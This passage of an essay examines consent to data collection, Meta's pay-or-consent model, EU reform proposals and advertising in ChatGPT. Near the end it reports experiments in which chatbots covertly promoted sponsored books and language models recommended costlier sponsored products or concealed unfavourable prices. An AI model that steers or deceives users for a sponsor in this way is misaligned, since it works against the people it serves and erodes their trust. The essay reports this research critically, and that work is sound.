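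Meta has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. It also challenged the EDPB's opinion, lost, and has appealed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the General Court upheld the 2023 ban on 9 December 2026 and found that Meta had not shown that less intrusive means would fail to serve its interests. Meta can appeal on points of law. The judgment confirms that Meta needs consent, but it does not settle whether the consent it has collected since the ban is valid.

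### The case for the bargain

The best argument for Meta is that adults may decide what to do with their own information. People often give up important rights for money. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement gives up some of her freedom of speech, and a boxer accepts blows that would otherwise be assaults. Someone who would rather share her browsing history than pay €10 has made a judgement about her own life. A subscription also addresses critics' complaint that companies never tell people what their data are worth, because it shows users a price.

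Meta's lawyer Tim Lamb also complains of unfair treatment in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025). He says that authorities in France, Denmark and Germany have accepted paid subscriptions as an alternative to consent, and that Meta is the only company in Europe not allowed to offer just those two options. He argues that nobody expects telephone companies or newspapers to work for nothing, however essential they are. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, similarly warned that the EDPB was creating a "two-speed data protection regime".

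There is good reason to treat Meta differently from a newspaper, though. A reader who dislikes one paper's terms can read another and lose little, but people who leave a social network can't take their groups or followers with them. The EDPB gives the examples of parents who organise their children's activities in a group and people who have built up a following over years.

The fee is also too high for what it replaces. Facebook earned about $23 per European user in the last quarter of 2023, or a little under $8 a month. If tracking accounted for 52% of that, the highest common estimate of its value to websites, a user who refused tracking but still saw advertisements would have cost Meta about $4 a month. The subscription started at €9.99 on the web and €12.99 on phones because it also removed the advertisements. The comparison is rough, since the price included sales tax and subscribers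 are probably worth more to advertisers than the average user. But someone who objected only to being profiled had to pay to remove all advertising.

The free option removes most of this difficulty. Since November 2024, Europeans who refuse tracking have had to put up with interruptions and some hard-to-find settings, which is a small sacrifice. Critics who think users' agreement still doesn't justify the collection need an argument that would apply even if refusing were easy.

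### What people can know when they click

Companies usually inform people about how their data will be used and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach "privacy self-management", and he argued in 2013 that even a careful person cannot do it. Too many companies hold data about her, he wrote, and harmless facts become revealing when somebody combines them. The harm may also come years later, from a firm she has never heard of. According to a 2008 estimate, an American would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site she visited.

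Shorter notices would not solve the problem. Helen Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox": a notice simple enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and nobody reads one that includes them. For example, "we share data with partners to show you relevant ads" is easy to understand, but it omits the hundreds of bidders in an advertising auction and the brokers who may keep the data they receive. According to BEUC, Meta's 2026 screens describe the benefits of personalised advertising without mentioning the tracking behind it.

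A defender can point out that patients consent to surgery without understanding anaesthetics, a comparison that Nissenbaum and the information scientist Solon Barocas have considered. Patients don't have to understand everything, because surgeons must act in their patients' interest and can lose their licences, and an ethics committee has ruled out the worst options before patients sign. Consent to data collection can work the same way if other rules have already made most possible uses safe. An advertising platform works for the advertiser, so its users have less reason to consent without reading the terms.

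### Agreeing and giving up

Companies often take the number of users who click "accept" as evidence that people like the exchange. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this in a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans. In it, 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and believed they had already lost it. The researchers called this group resigned. People who knew more about how marketing works were more likely to be resigned, which is a problem for the view that better information would make consent meaningful.

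Draper and Turow argued in 2019 that companies cultivate this "digital resignation" by reassuring people after a scandal, burying the settings, writing in jargon and giving surveillance friendly names. The phrase "free of charge" on Meta's consent screen, which BEUC complained about, is a good example. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked the EU's highest court whether a company misleads consumers by calling a service free while it exploits their data.

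People who agree to data collection may be resigned to it, or they may not care much about it. It is easy to say in a survey that you want control, and someone who says so but never opens the settings may simply have other priorities. One way to tell the difference is to make refusing easy and see what happens. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the campaign group noyb says that more than 99% of people agree when the alternative is to pay. When Apple's prompt let people refuse with one tap, most of them did. The two figures come from different countries and different questions, but such a large gap is hard to explain if nearly everyone who agrees is content.

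### What others reveal about those who refuse

Even if everyone who agreed were well informed and could have refused at no cost, their agreement would still affect people who said no. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority".

Imagine a social network with a million users, of whom 200,000 agree to tracking. From their visits to betting sites, the network learns that 20,000 of them, or 10%, bet every week. It also sees which of its million users follow accounts that give football tips, because it has to deliver the posts. Among the consenting users, 60% of weekly gamblers and 5% of the others follow such accounts. Suppose the people who refused behave the same way.

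| | Agreed to tracking | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Weekly gamblers who follow tipsters | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Others who follow tipsters | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Gamblers as a share of followers | 57% | 57% |

The network can calculate the 57% in the first column directly (12,000 out of 21,000). It has never tracked anyone in the second column, but it can guess that each of the 84,000 tipster-followers there has a 57% chance of being a weekly gambler, almost six times the rate for users in general. At that rate, 36,000 of them are not weekly gamblers, but they may start seeing offers from bookmakers anyway.

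The network needs far fewer than 200,000 people to agree. If only 2,000 people (one user in 500) agreed, about 210 of them would follow tipsters, and the estimate would typically be within 3 or 4 percentage points of the truth. A user who persuades thousands of others to refuse therefore gains almost no protection from this kind of inference. Real systems use many weak signals instead of one strong one, so they need more people, but the same reasoning applies.

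The example only works if the people who refuse are similar to those who agree. They may well not be, just as the people who answered Facebook's vaccine survey were not typical Americans. But a network can check by showing betting advertisements to some followers and counting the clicks.

The GDPR partly answers this. If the network records a 57% score beside a woman's name, it is processing her personal data and needs a legal ground, so her refusal should prevent it. But the network could switch to contextual advertising and show everyone bookmakers' advertisements beside tipsters' posts. This does little harm, because anyone could have guessed that tipsters attract gamblers. It is more troubling when nobody would guess the pattern, for example if people who follow certain recipe accounts turned out to be recovering from an illness.

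### Viljoen and relations between people

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, builds a theory on this feature of data. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations among people who share some characteristic. In one example, a man shares a photograph of his tattoo, and the police later use a system built from such pictures to detain someone else with a similar tattoo, while the man who chose to share his photograph is unharmed.

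Viljoen argues that companies collect data mostly for the sake of the horizontal relations. One person's clicks are worth little on their own, but become valuable because they help predict what similar people will do. Yet the law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation. So do proposals to pay people for their data or strengthen their right to refuse, since both leave each decision to one individual, and paying the man with the tattoo more would not help the man in the cell.

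Viljoen concludes that people should decide through democratic institutions which data to collect and for what purpose. Those institutions could forbid practices that many individuals would accept, or require people to take part when they would rather not, as a census does. If a city in a drought needs to know how much water each household uses, one owner's refusal shifts the burden to the neighbours.

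This is a better account of the gambling example than any theory based on consent. But the Amsterdam registry illustrates a danger in it, since a legitimate public body kept those records. A majority can also vote to watch a minority. The horizontal relation is therefore a reason to add collective rules to individual rights, not to replace those rights. Viljoen's theory also deals less with how much a public body may collect than with who should decide.

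### Véliz's proposal to end the trade

In *Privacy Is Power* (2020), Carissa Véliz proposes banning the trade in personal data, whether or not users agree to it, and banning personalised advertising, which provides most of the demand for that data. She argues that even very capitalist societies don't let people sell votes or organs, and that personal data should be treated the same way. The EDPB comes close to this position when it writes that personal data "cannot be considered as a tradeable commodity", but it does not forbid fees.

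A state forbids the sale of votes because someone who buys enough of them gains power over everybody, including those who would never sell, and not because a voter might get a bad price. Similarly, a network can use 2,000 people's data to learn about a million. The comparison fails for data that reveal little about anyone else, or nothing that matters, such as the tyre size a cyclist gives a shop.

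Opponents call the ban paternalistic. If a well-informed man likes personalised advertisements and wants to exchange his data for access to Facebook, the state seems to be protecting him from himself. Part of the answer is that the ban also protects other people from inferences drawn about them from his data, just as a rule against smoking in restaurants protects the staff. That argument supports banning sensitive inferences more strongly than it supports banning all personalisation. Legislators could still give him much of what he wants by allowing advertisements on subjects he has picked himself, as the EDPB suggests, since a company would not need to watch him to show him bicycle offers.

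The harm to small advertisers is a more serious problem. Lamb reports that less personalised advertisements produce 70% fewer purchases and other results on Meta's own services, and 61% fewer elsewhere. Both Lamb and Wernerfelt's experiment found that small firms suffer most. Lamb's figures probably exaggerate the effect of a ban because advertisers can still turn to people who allow tracking, as they could in the cookie experiments.

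Advertising prices would also adjust. Suppose a shop pays €20 for a thousand advertisements and makes ten sales, so each sale costs it €2 in advertising. If the same number of advertisements brings only three sales, the shop will pay no more than €6 for them, which keeps the cost per sale at €2. The platform then loses €14 and the shop loses seven sales. Some of those customers would have bought from another shop, and some would find this one by searching. A new shop selling something that people do not know to look for would still be worse off, and a ban would probably help established brands.

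Lamb also says that users of the less personalised version closed advertisements as "irrelevant" or "repetitive" almost 800% more often. This figure is hard to interpret without the original rate, since a rise from one advertisement in 10,000 to nine in 10,000 would be an 800% increase.

The remaining objection to a ban is that free services would disappear, which is a greater danger for newspapers than for Facebook. But newspapers also compete with Meta for advertisers. In November 2025 a Spanish court ordered Meta to pay digital media companies about $550 million, ruling that it had gained an unfair advantage over them by using personal data unlawfully. A ban that covered everybody would remove that advantage, though it is uncertain how much advertising money would return to newspapers rather than go to search advertising.

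A ban on all trade in personal data also needs careful exceptions. Banks ask credit agencies whether an applicant has repaid earlier loans, and hospitals pay laboratories that handle patients' samples. A carelessly drafted law would catch both, though neither is a market in profiles. A sensible first step would be to forbid brokers from selling data about people who have never dealt with them, and to forbid advertising based on sensitive inferences. Those rules would prevent the worst uses without first settling whether to allow personalised advertising at all.

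### Europe's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises its main points. Data under a pseudonym would no longer count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person. Companies could rely on legitimate interests to train AI systems on personal data, subject to conditions. People could set their choice about tracking once, in the browser, and websites would have to respect it.

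The new definition might have greatly affected advertising auctions. A bidder that received an encrypted identifier for someone reading a page about depression could have argued that it had no means of identifying the reader, and that the GDPR therefore did not apply to it.

The browser setting was the only part that privacy groups liked. It would have made refusing as easy as agreeing and spared people hundreds of decisions, which is the best practical answer to Solove's point about scale. It would not have addressed inferences from other people's data. PPC Land reported that Germany, France and Poland opposed the setting. A Google-commissioned study warned of the economic cost, but the campaigners at noyb called its figures "completely far-fetched".

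On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their position. They kept the existing definition of personal data and dropped the browser setting. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they want to let websites set cookies without consent for more purposes, such as measuring audiences, and to stop them from repeating a question for four months after a user answers it. They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

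The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the governments only after that. The current rules remain in force until they reach a deal.

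## Advertising in ChatGPT: personal data from conversations

European regulators spent years pressing Meta for a free version of Facebook with advertisements that did not depend on a record of the user. OpenAI offered something similar as soon as it put advertisements into ChatGPT in February 2026. People who switch off personalisation keep the free service, and their current conversation largely determines which advertisements they see. This is close to contextual advertising, which critics of tracking usually recommend. But users may tell a chatbot about their debts, their doubts about their marriage and what they are thinking of doing about both, so a single conversation can reveal more than a year of browsing records would.

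### From recipes to customer lists

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, announced the plan in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). She promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that OpenAI would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spend with the chatbot. The advertisements would relate to the current conversation, so someone planning a Mexican dinner might see one for hot sauce.

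The test began three weeks later with adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that by then OpenAI was also matching advertisements to people's past chats and to the advertisements they had clicked on or hidden. In the same post, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting".

OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced in May a website where any business can buy its own advertisements, along with the option to pay by the click. Outside observers noticed that month that advertisers could upload customer lists. The feature reached many more accounts in July, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*. By the end of August, the advertising business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

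OpenAI moved from topic-based ad matching to using past chats and customer lists in about six months. Google took years to make the same shift, and OpenAI was presumably faster because it could copy an existing industry. Zuboff's theory predicts the direction of this shift, but OpenAI also kept a version without past chats, so the earlier business model can survive alongside the later one.

### How a conversation becomes an auction

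EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for eight, for example, the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when their meanings are similar. It then looks for ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. A language model trained for the task also interprets the conversation and suggests ads. The system then checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant, likely to attract interest and has budget left.

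An auction program, rather than the language model, chooses the winner and sets the price. A final check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer with a label.

OpenAI says it weighs relevance and bids, but it does not publish a formula. Suppose it multiplies the bid by the chance of a click, as in the bicycle example. A supermarket bids $4 per click and the system expects 2% of viewers to click, so showing its advertisement is worth 8 cents. A meal-kit company bids $3 with an expected click rate of 1%, so its advertisement is worth 3 cents and the supermarket wins.

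The meal-kit company can change this by uploading a list of former subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, advertisers can multiply their maximum bid by 0.1 to 10 for people on a list. With a multiplier of 5, the company bids $15 for the man, the showing is worth 15 cents, and the company wins. He sees an advertisement that fits his question, but he has no obvious way of knowing that he sees it because he once cancelled a subscription.

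### Keeping the answer apart

The model that writes ChatGPT's answers runs separately from the advertising system and can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. This is better protection than an instruction to be fair, because the model can't praise a sponsor it has no information about.

Advertising in ChatGPT still has the problem that Brin and Page noticed in 1998, when an airline had paid for an advertisement that a better search result would have made unnecessary. OpenAI earns money when people click on advertisements below the answer. If ChatGPT names the best hot sauce and the cheapest shop that sells it, fewer people will have a reason to click. Nobody has shown that OpenAI makes its answers less complete to get more clicks. But the company both trains the model and sells the advertisements, and its evidence that trust remains unaffected comes from its own measurements.

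### What advertisers upload and what they learn

The journalist Joseph Cox bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to find out how the advertising system works, as he reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026). Both carried the message that ChatGPT isn't private and linked to an article by his publication, 404 Media, about contractors who read users' chats for OpenAI. He wrote a "context hint", a note about the conversations in which an advertisement would be relevant, to reach people who discuss privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT, or current technology.

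OpenAI therefore cannot reply that no human looks at the data, at least for some chats. Cox also found that advertisers can build an audience from email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. They can upload the addresses as they are or hashed. Hashing scrambles an address into a string of characters, but the same address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can still match it to an account.

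OpenAI limits how advertisers can use the lists they upload. An advertiser can target the people on a list only if at least 25,000 of them match ChatGPT users. Cox gives the minimum as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI counts matches, so a list would need 50,000 entries if half of them matched. Lists with fewer matches can be used only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that being on a list does not by itself cause anyone to see an advertisement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told 404 Media that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.

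The marketing site Digital Applied (2026) adds that OpenAI's terms forbid advertisers from uploading data from brokers. The rule is sensible, but Mobilewalla broke a similar one. OpenAI receives a column of email addresses, which does not show where the advertiser got them.

OpenAI also promises that advertisers never see conversations, but an advertiser can still learn something about them. Suppose an insurer uploads a list of 100,000 customers, limits a campaign to them, and writes a hint describing people who are comparing insurers. One customer who has been asking ChatGPT whether she should switch clicks on the advertisement and logs in to her account. Because OpenAI lets advertisers put a tracking code in the link, the insurer can tell which advertisement brought her and guess that she is thinking of leaving. The guess may be wrong, because hints only guide the matching, but she has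 still revealed part of what she discussed without OpenAI breaking its promise.

Data also flows from advertisers to OpenAI. Sellers can report what visitors do after clicking an ad, either through a piece of code on their websites called a pixel or directly from their own servers. This gives OpenAI the kind of outside record that Meta lost when iPhone users refused tracking. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can also bid through Magnite and PubMatic, two firms from the ad auction business that serves newspapers. If OpenAI ever broke its privacy promise and sent bidders the subject of a chat, it would recreate the bid request with far more personal content.

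### Whose past chats count

Reports disagree about whether past chats influence the ads users see. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, writes that ChatGPT does not use what it remembers to choose ads until a user opts in. OpenAI's launch post describes matching ads to past chats as normal practice. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, resolves most of the disagreement by making an exception for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Pogorelec's article names no region, but it appeared on the day in August when OpenAI opened its advertising website to businesses in Europe, so she is probably describing the European version.

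| User | What ChatGPT can use to choose advertisements |
|---|---|
| Outside Switzerland and the EEA, personalisation on | Current chat, general location, language, reactions to earlier advertisements, and past chats and memory unless the user switches these off |
| Outside Switzerland and the EEA, personalisation off | Current chat, general location, language |
| Switzerland and the EEA | Current chat and limited context such as general location, until OpenAI offers personalisation there |
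| Plus and more expensive plans, temporary chats, accounts identified as under 18 | No advertisements |

Britain is not among the exceptions, so users there presumably get the personalised version. The help page's list of signals omits uploaded customer lists, although these matter to anyone deciding whether to switch personalisation off. OpenAI advises advertisers not to use customer lists in the EEA while personalisation is unavailable there. This suggests that OpenAI regards them as a form of personalisation, and that switching personalisation off may also remove a user from the lists.

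OpenAI does not show advertisements near topics it considers sensitive, including health, mental health and politics. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions whether a language model can recognise such topics among billions of personal questions. If 50,000 in every million conversations concern health, a filter that recognises 98% of them will still leave 1,000 open to advertisers. Conversations that never mention the sensitive subject are harder to recognise. For example, a man who asks for dinners low in potassium probably has a kidney condition or cooks for someone who does.

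Protecting children has a similar drawback. To guess who is under 18, OpenAI uses the times of day people write and the general topics they discuss, so it has to profile all users to protect the children among them.

### Meta, Google, Anthropic and encryption

Meta uses conversations more freely. Since December 2025 it has used what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talks about hiking may later see advertisements for boots. Meta excludes subjects such as religion, health and politics, and did not initially introduce the practice in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere people could avoid it only by not talking to the assistant. A user who sees an advertisement below an answer can tell roughly what prompted it, whereas the hiker may see the boots days later in a different app. Meta's practice is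 therefore the clearer violation on Nissenbaum's account.

Google shows advertisements in the AI-written parts of its search results but has kept them out of its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI division, said that Google had no plans to put advertisements in Gemini and that OpenAI's early move into advertising had surprised him. Google could wait because it already earns money when the same people search.

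Anthropic promised in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertisements and of product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that if someone mentioned sleeping badly, an assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while advertising would give it a reason to look for something to sell. It also argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to use the assistant more. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so the promise costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also said that it would explain its reasons if it ever changed its mind, which is honest but shows that the company can withdraw the promise.

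Véliz's idea of robust privacy requires more than a company's promise, and some assistants are designed to protect users without relying on one. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched Confer, an assistant that encrypts each message on the user's device. Only a sealed part of the server's processor can decrypt the message, and the user's software can check which program runs there. Small models can also run on the user's phone. These designs stop a company from building a file of conversations. But as with Google's Privacy Sandbox, software inside the sealed part could still choose an advertisement if the company allowed it.

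Conversations can also get out through trackers, as well as through advertising. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA. A title such as "Telling my wife I lost my job" reveals a lot by itself. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services on the chatbots' pages active. Smaller companies can be harder to hold to account. The Capitol Forum, a news service, showed the founder of one chatbot, DeepAI, 11 advertisements that it had received there. He said that one of his two named advertising partners had not served them, and the other partner also denied serving them.

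### Why people confide

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet soon after she began trying it, she asked him to leave the room.

Today's assistants converse far better than earlier chatbots, and their manners affect what people tell them. In a 2020 experiment, Carolin Ischen and her colleagues found that people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one and were more likely to follow its recommendation, because they saw it as more human and worried less about privacy. But the human-like chatbot had no such advantage over an ordinary website, so the difference may be due as much to the machine-like chatbot discouraging people as to the human-like one encouraging them.

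Carissa Véliz argued in *Nature* in 2023 that chatbots should not use emojis, because people respond emotionally to signs of feeling and a chatbot has no feelings. Users reveal secrets to a chatbot and receive replies, which weakens the possible defense that novels also move readers with feelings nobody has. A chatbot's warmth becomes a problem for autonomy mainly when someone profits from what it leads users to reveal.

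OpenAI took a step towards this in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which announced a test of Sponsored Agents. People who click on an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by the business, which sees only the messages they send it directly. That protects the earlier chat, but the agent, unlike a poster, can ask what a customer is worried about and answer each objection. A human salesman can do this too, but the customer knows that he works for the shop. The sponsored agent appears in the same window as an assistant that she treats as being on her side, and it writes much like that assistant.

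### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge think companies will go on to trade in people's plans. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) they contrast this with the attention economy, in which platforms sell the time people spend looking at a screen. In an intention economy, a company would use conversations to work out what someone intends to do, sell that information to the highest bidder while it is fresh, and steer the person towards the buyer. In one of their examples, an assistant remembers that a user feels overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had talked about.

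Much of their evidence consists of statements by companies and executives about what they hope to build, including a request by OpenAI for data that expresses human intention. Doctorow's objection to Zuboff applies here too, since wanting to build something doesn't prove that a company can. Search engines have also long used data about people's intentions. In 2003, the journalist John Battelle called Google's record of searches a "database of intentions."

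But OpenAI's description of its business has since come close to theirs. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Someone who searches for "evening accounting course" reveals that she wants a course. In a conversation, she may also reveal that she hates her job, has £2,000 in savings and is afraid of telling her husband.

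In the Dutch competition to predict births, people's own stated intentions predicted births better than most of the models did, which is a reason to take the use of personal data from conversations seriously. People now volunteer such statements in conversations with ChatGPT. A company that has them can predict well with much less surveillance of the older kind, which is an uncomfortable implication of the view that most benefits do not require so much data.

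Chaudhary and Penn's most disturbing idea is that a system could identify an intention before the person has formed it. Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT about stress in March, notice periods in April and living on one salary in May. She has not decided to resign, but the system may guess that people who ask these questions often do resign, and a college could then reach her while she is still undecided. The cyclist who buys tyres already has her aim, and the advertisement only affects how she pursues it. Autonomy includes forming one's own aims, so an interested party has a more serious kind of influence when it reaches someone who is still forming them.

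That doesn't make every such advertisement wrong. A college that tells her about a course she can afford may help her to think. Her complaint would be much stronger if the assistant's own advice favoured resigning because colleges had paid for that.

### Experiments on chatbots that sell

Several researchers have tested the effects of putting advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI says it does not allow. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and his colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies. They assigned 179 people to versions with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. People had trouble noticing the advertisements and gave higher ratings to answers with unlabelled ones. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy.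 The study shows that satisfaction ratings are a poor defence of hidden advertising, although it was small and measured opinions instead of purchases.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

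| How people chose a book | Share who took a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that gave sponsored books better places | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |

Placement on the page led people to choose sponsored books about two percentage points more often than chance, compared with about 41 points for persuasion in conversation. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, fewer than one person in ten detected it.

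This is by far the largest commercial effect in any of the experiments so far, and it makes it less reassuring that the effects were small in Facebook's test (a fifth of a word) and the beauty retailer's (80 extra sales). The finding is limited because the books were free, few participants can have cared strongly which unfamiliar title they took, and the chatbot was there to help them choose. People resist more when they already hold a view, as did the voters who spent eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot. But shoppers often ask for help because they have no settled preference.

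In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu and his colleagues placed language models in situations where the operator's income conflicted with the user's interest. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options in 94% of cases where this would interrupt a purchase, and Qwen 3 Next concealed unfavourable prices in 24% of cases. The results varied strongly with how much the model reasoned and how rich the user seemed.

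The tested models now have successors, and the test does not show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers, because OpenAI keeps the advertisements from the model that answers. The test matters more for the many businesses that build shopping assistants on such models and can give them any instructions. It is also the real justification for OpenAI's separation, because a model that knows who the sponsors are can't be relied on to ignore them.

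None of these large effects depended on a long record of the user. In experiments by Elyas Meguellati and colleagues, advertisements that a language model wrote to match people's personalities did about as well as human-written ones, with 51.1% of preferences against 48.9%. When the model instead used general persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, people preferred its advertisements by 59.1% to 40.9%. Rules on personal data would therefore miss much of the danger. A chatbot with no memory could still persuade someone to buy the sponsored book, so the law also has to cover whose interests an assistant serves and whether it may sell while giving advice.

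### Advertising and access for poorer users

Simo's main defence of the advertisements is that access to AI may widen or narrow existing inequalities, and that advertising lets people who cannot pay use strong models with fewer limits. This argument is stronger for AI than for social networks. A student in Lagos who can ask a good model to explain her chemistry homework gets help that richer students buy from tutors, and her family may not be able to spare $8 a month.

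Advertising does not yet pay for much of ChatGPT. A billion dollars a year in revenue, spread over the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT every week, comes to about $1 a year each. Many of them never see advertisements, and if only a fifth do, the revenue is about $5 a year for each person who sees them. The Go plan costs $96 a year, and Facebook earns far more than $5 from each North American user in a single quarter. Investors and subscribers paid for free use of ChatGPT for more than three years before the first advertisement appeared.

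The argument is therefore mostly about the future. To pay for strong models, OpenAI would have to earn many times more from each free user. It could do so by showing more advertisements, using more of what people say, or selling more persuasively, and its principles restrict all three to some degree. OpenAI deserves credit for letting free users refuse all advertisements, which Meta does not, although those who refuse get fewer messages and no image tools. Subscribers still get both privacy and the better service, while people who cannot afford to subscribe have to give up one of them.

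The defence that advertising gives poorer users access also justifies only part of what OpenAI does. In Europe, OpenAI sells advertisements without using past chats, and where it does personalise them, personalisation adds only part of the income. A chatbot probably needs tracking less than a newspaper does, since its users say what they want. The defence may justify showing an advertisement for hot sauce below a recipe, but it gives little support to searching users' old conversations to choose that advertisement.

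Financial advice is a useful precedent. Britain banned commissions from investment companies to financial advisers at the end of 2012, because an adviser paid by the seller has a reason to recommend the wrong product. Clients had to pay fees instead, and regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice. A ban on advertising in chatbots could have the same result. Rules that kept paid influence out of answers and made sellers' agents clearly distinct from the adviser would preserve most of the advertising income. The rules would also need outside inspectors with access to the models and their instructions, because the people who took the sponsored books could not tell that anyone had steered them.
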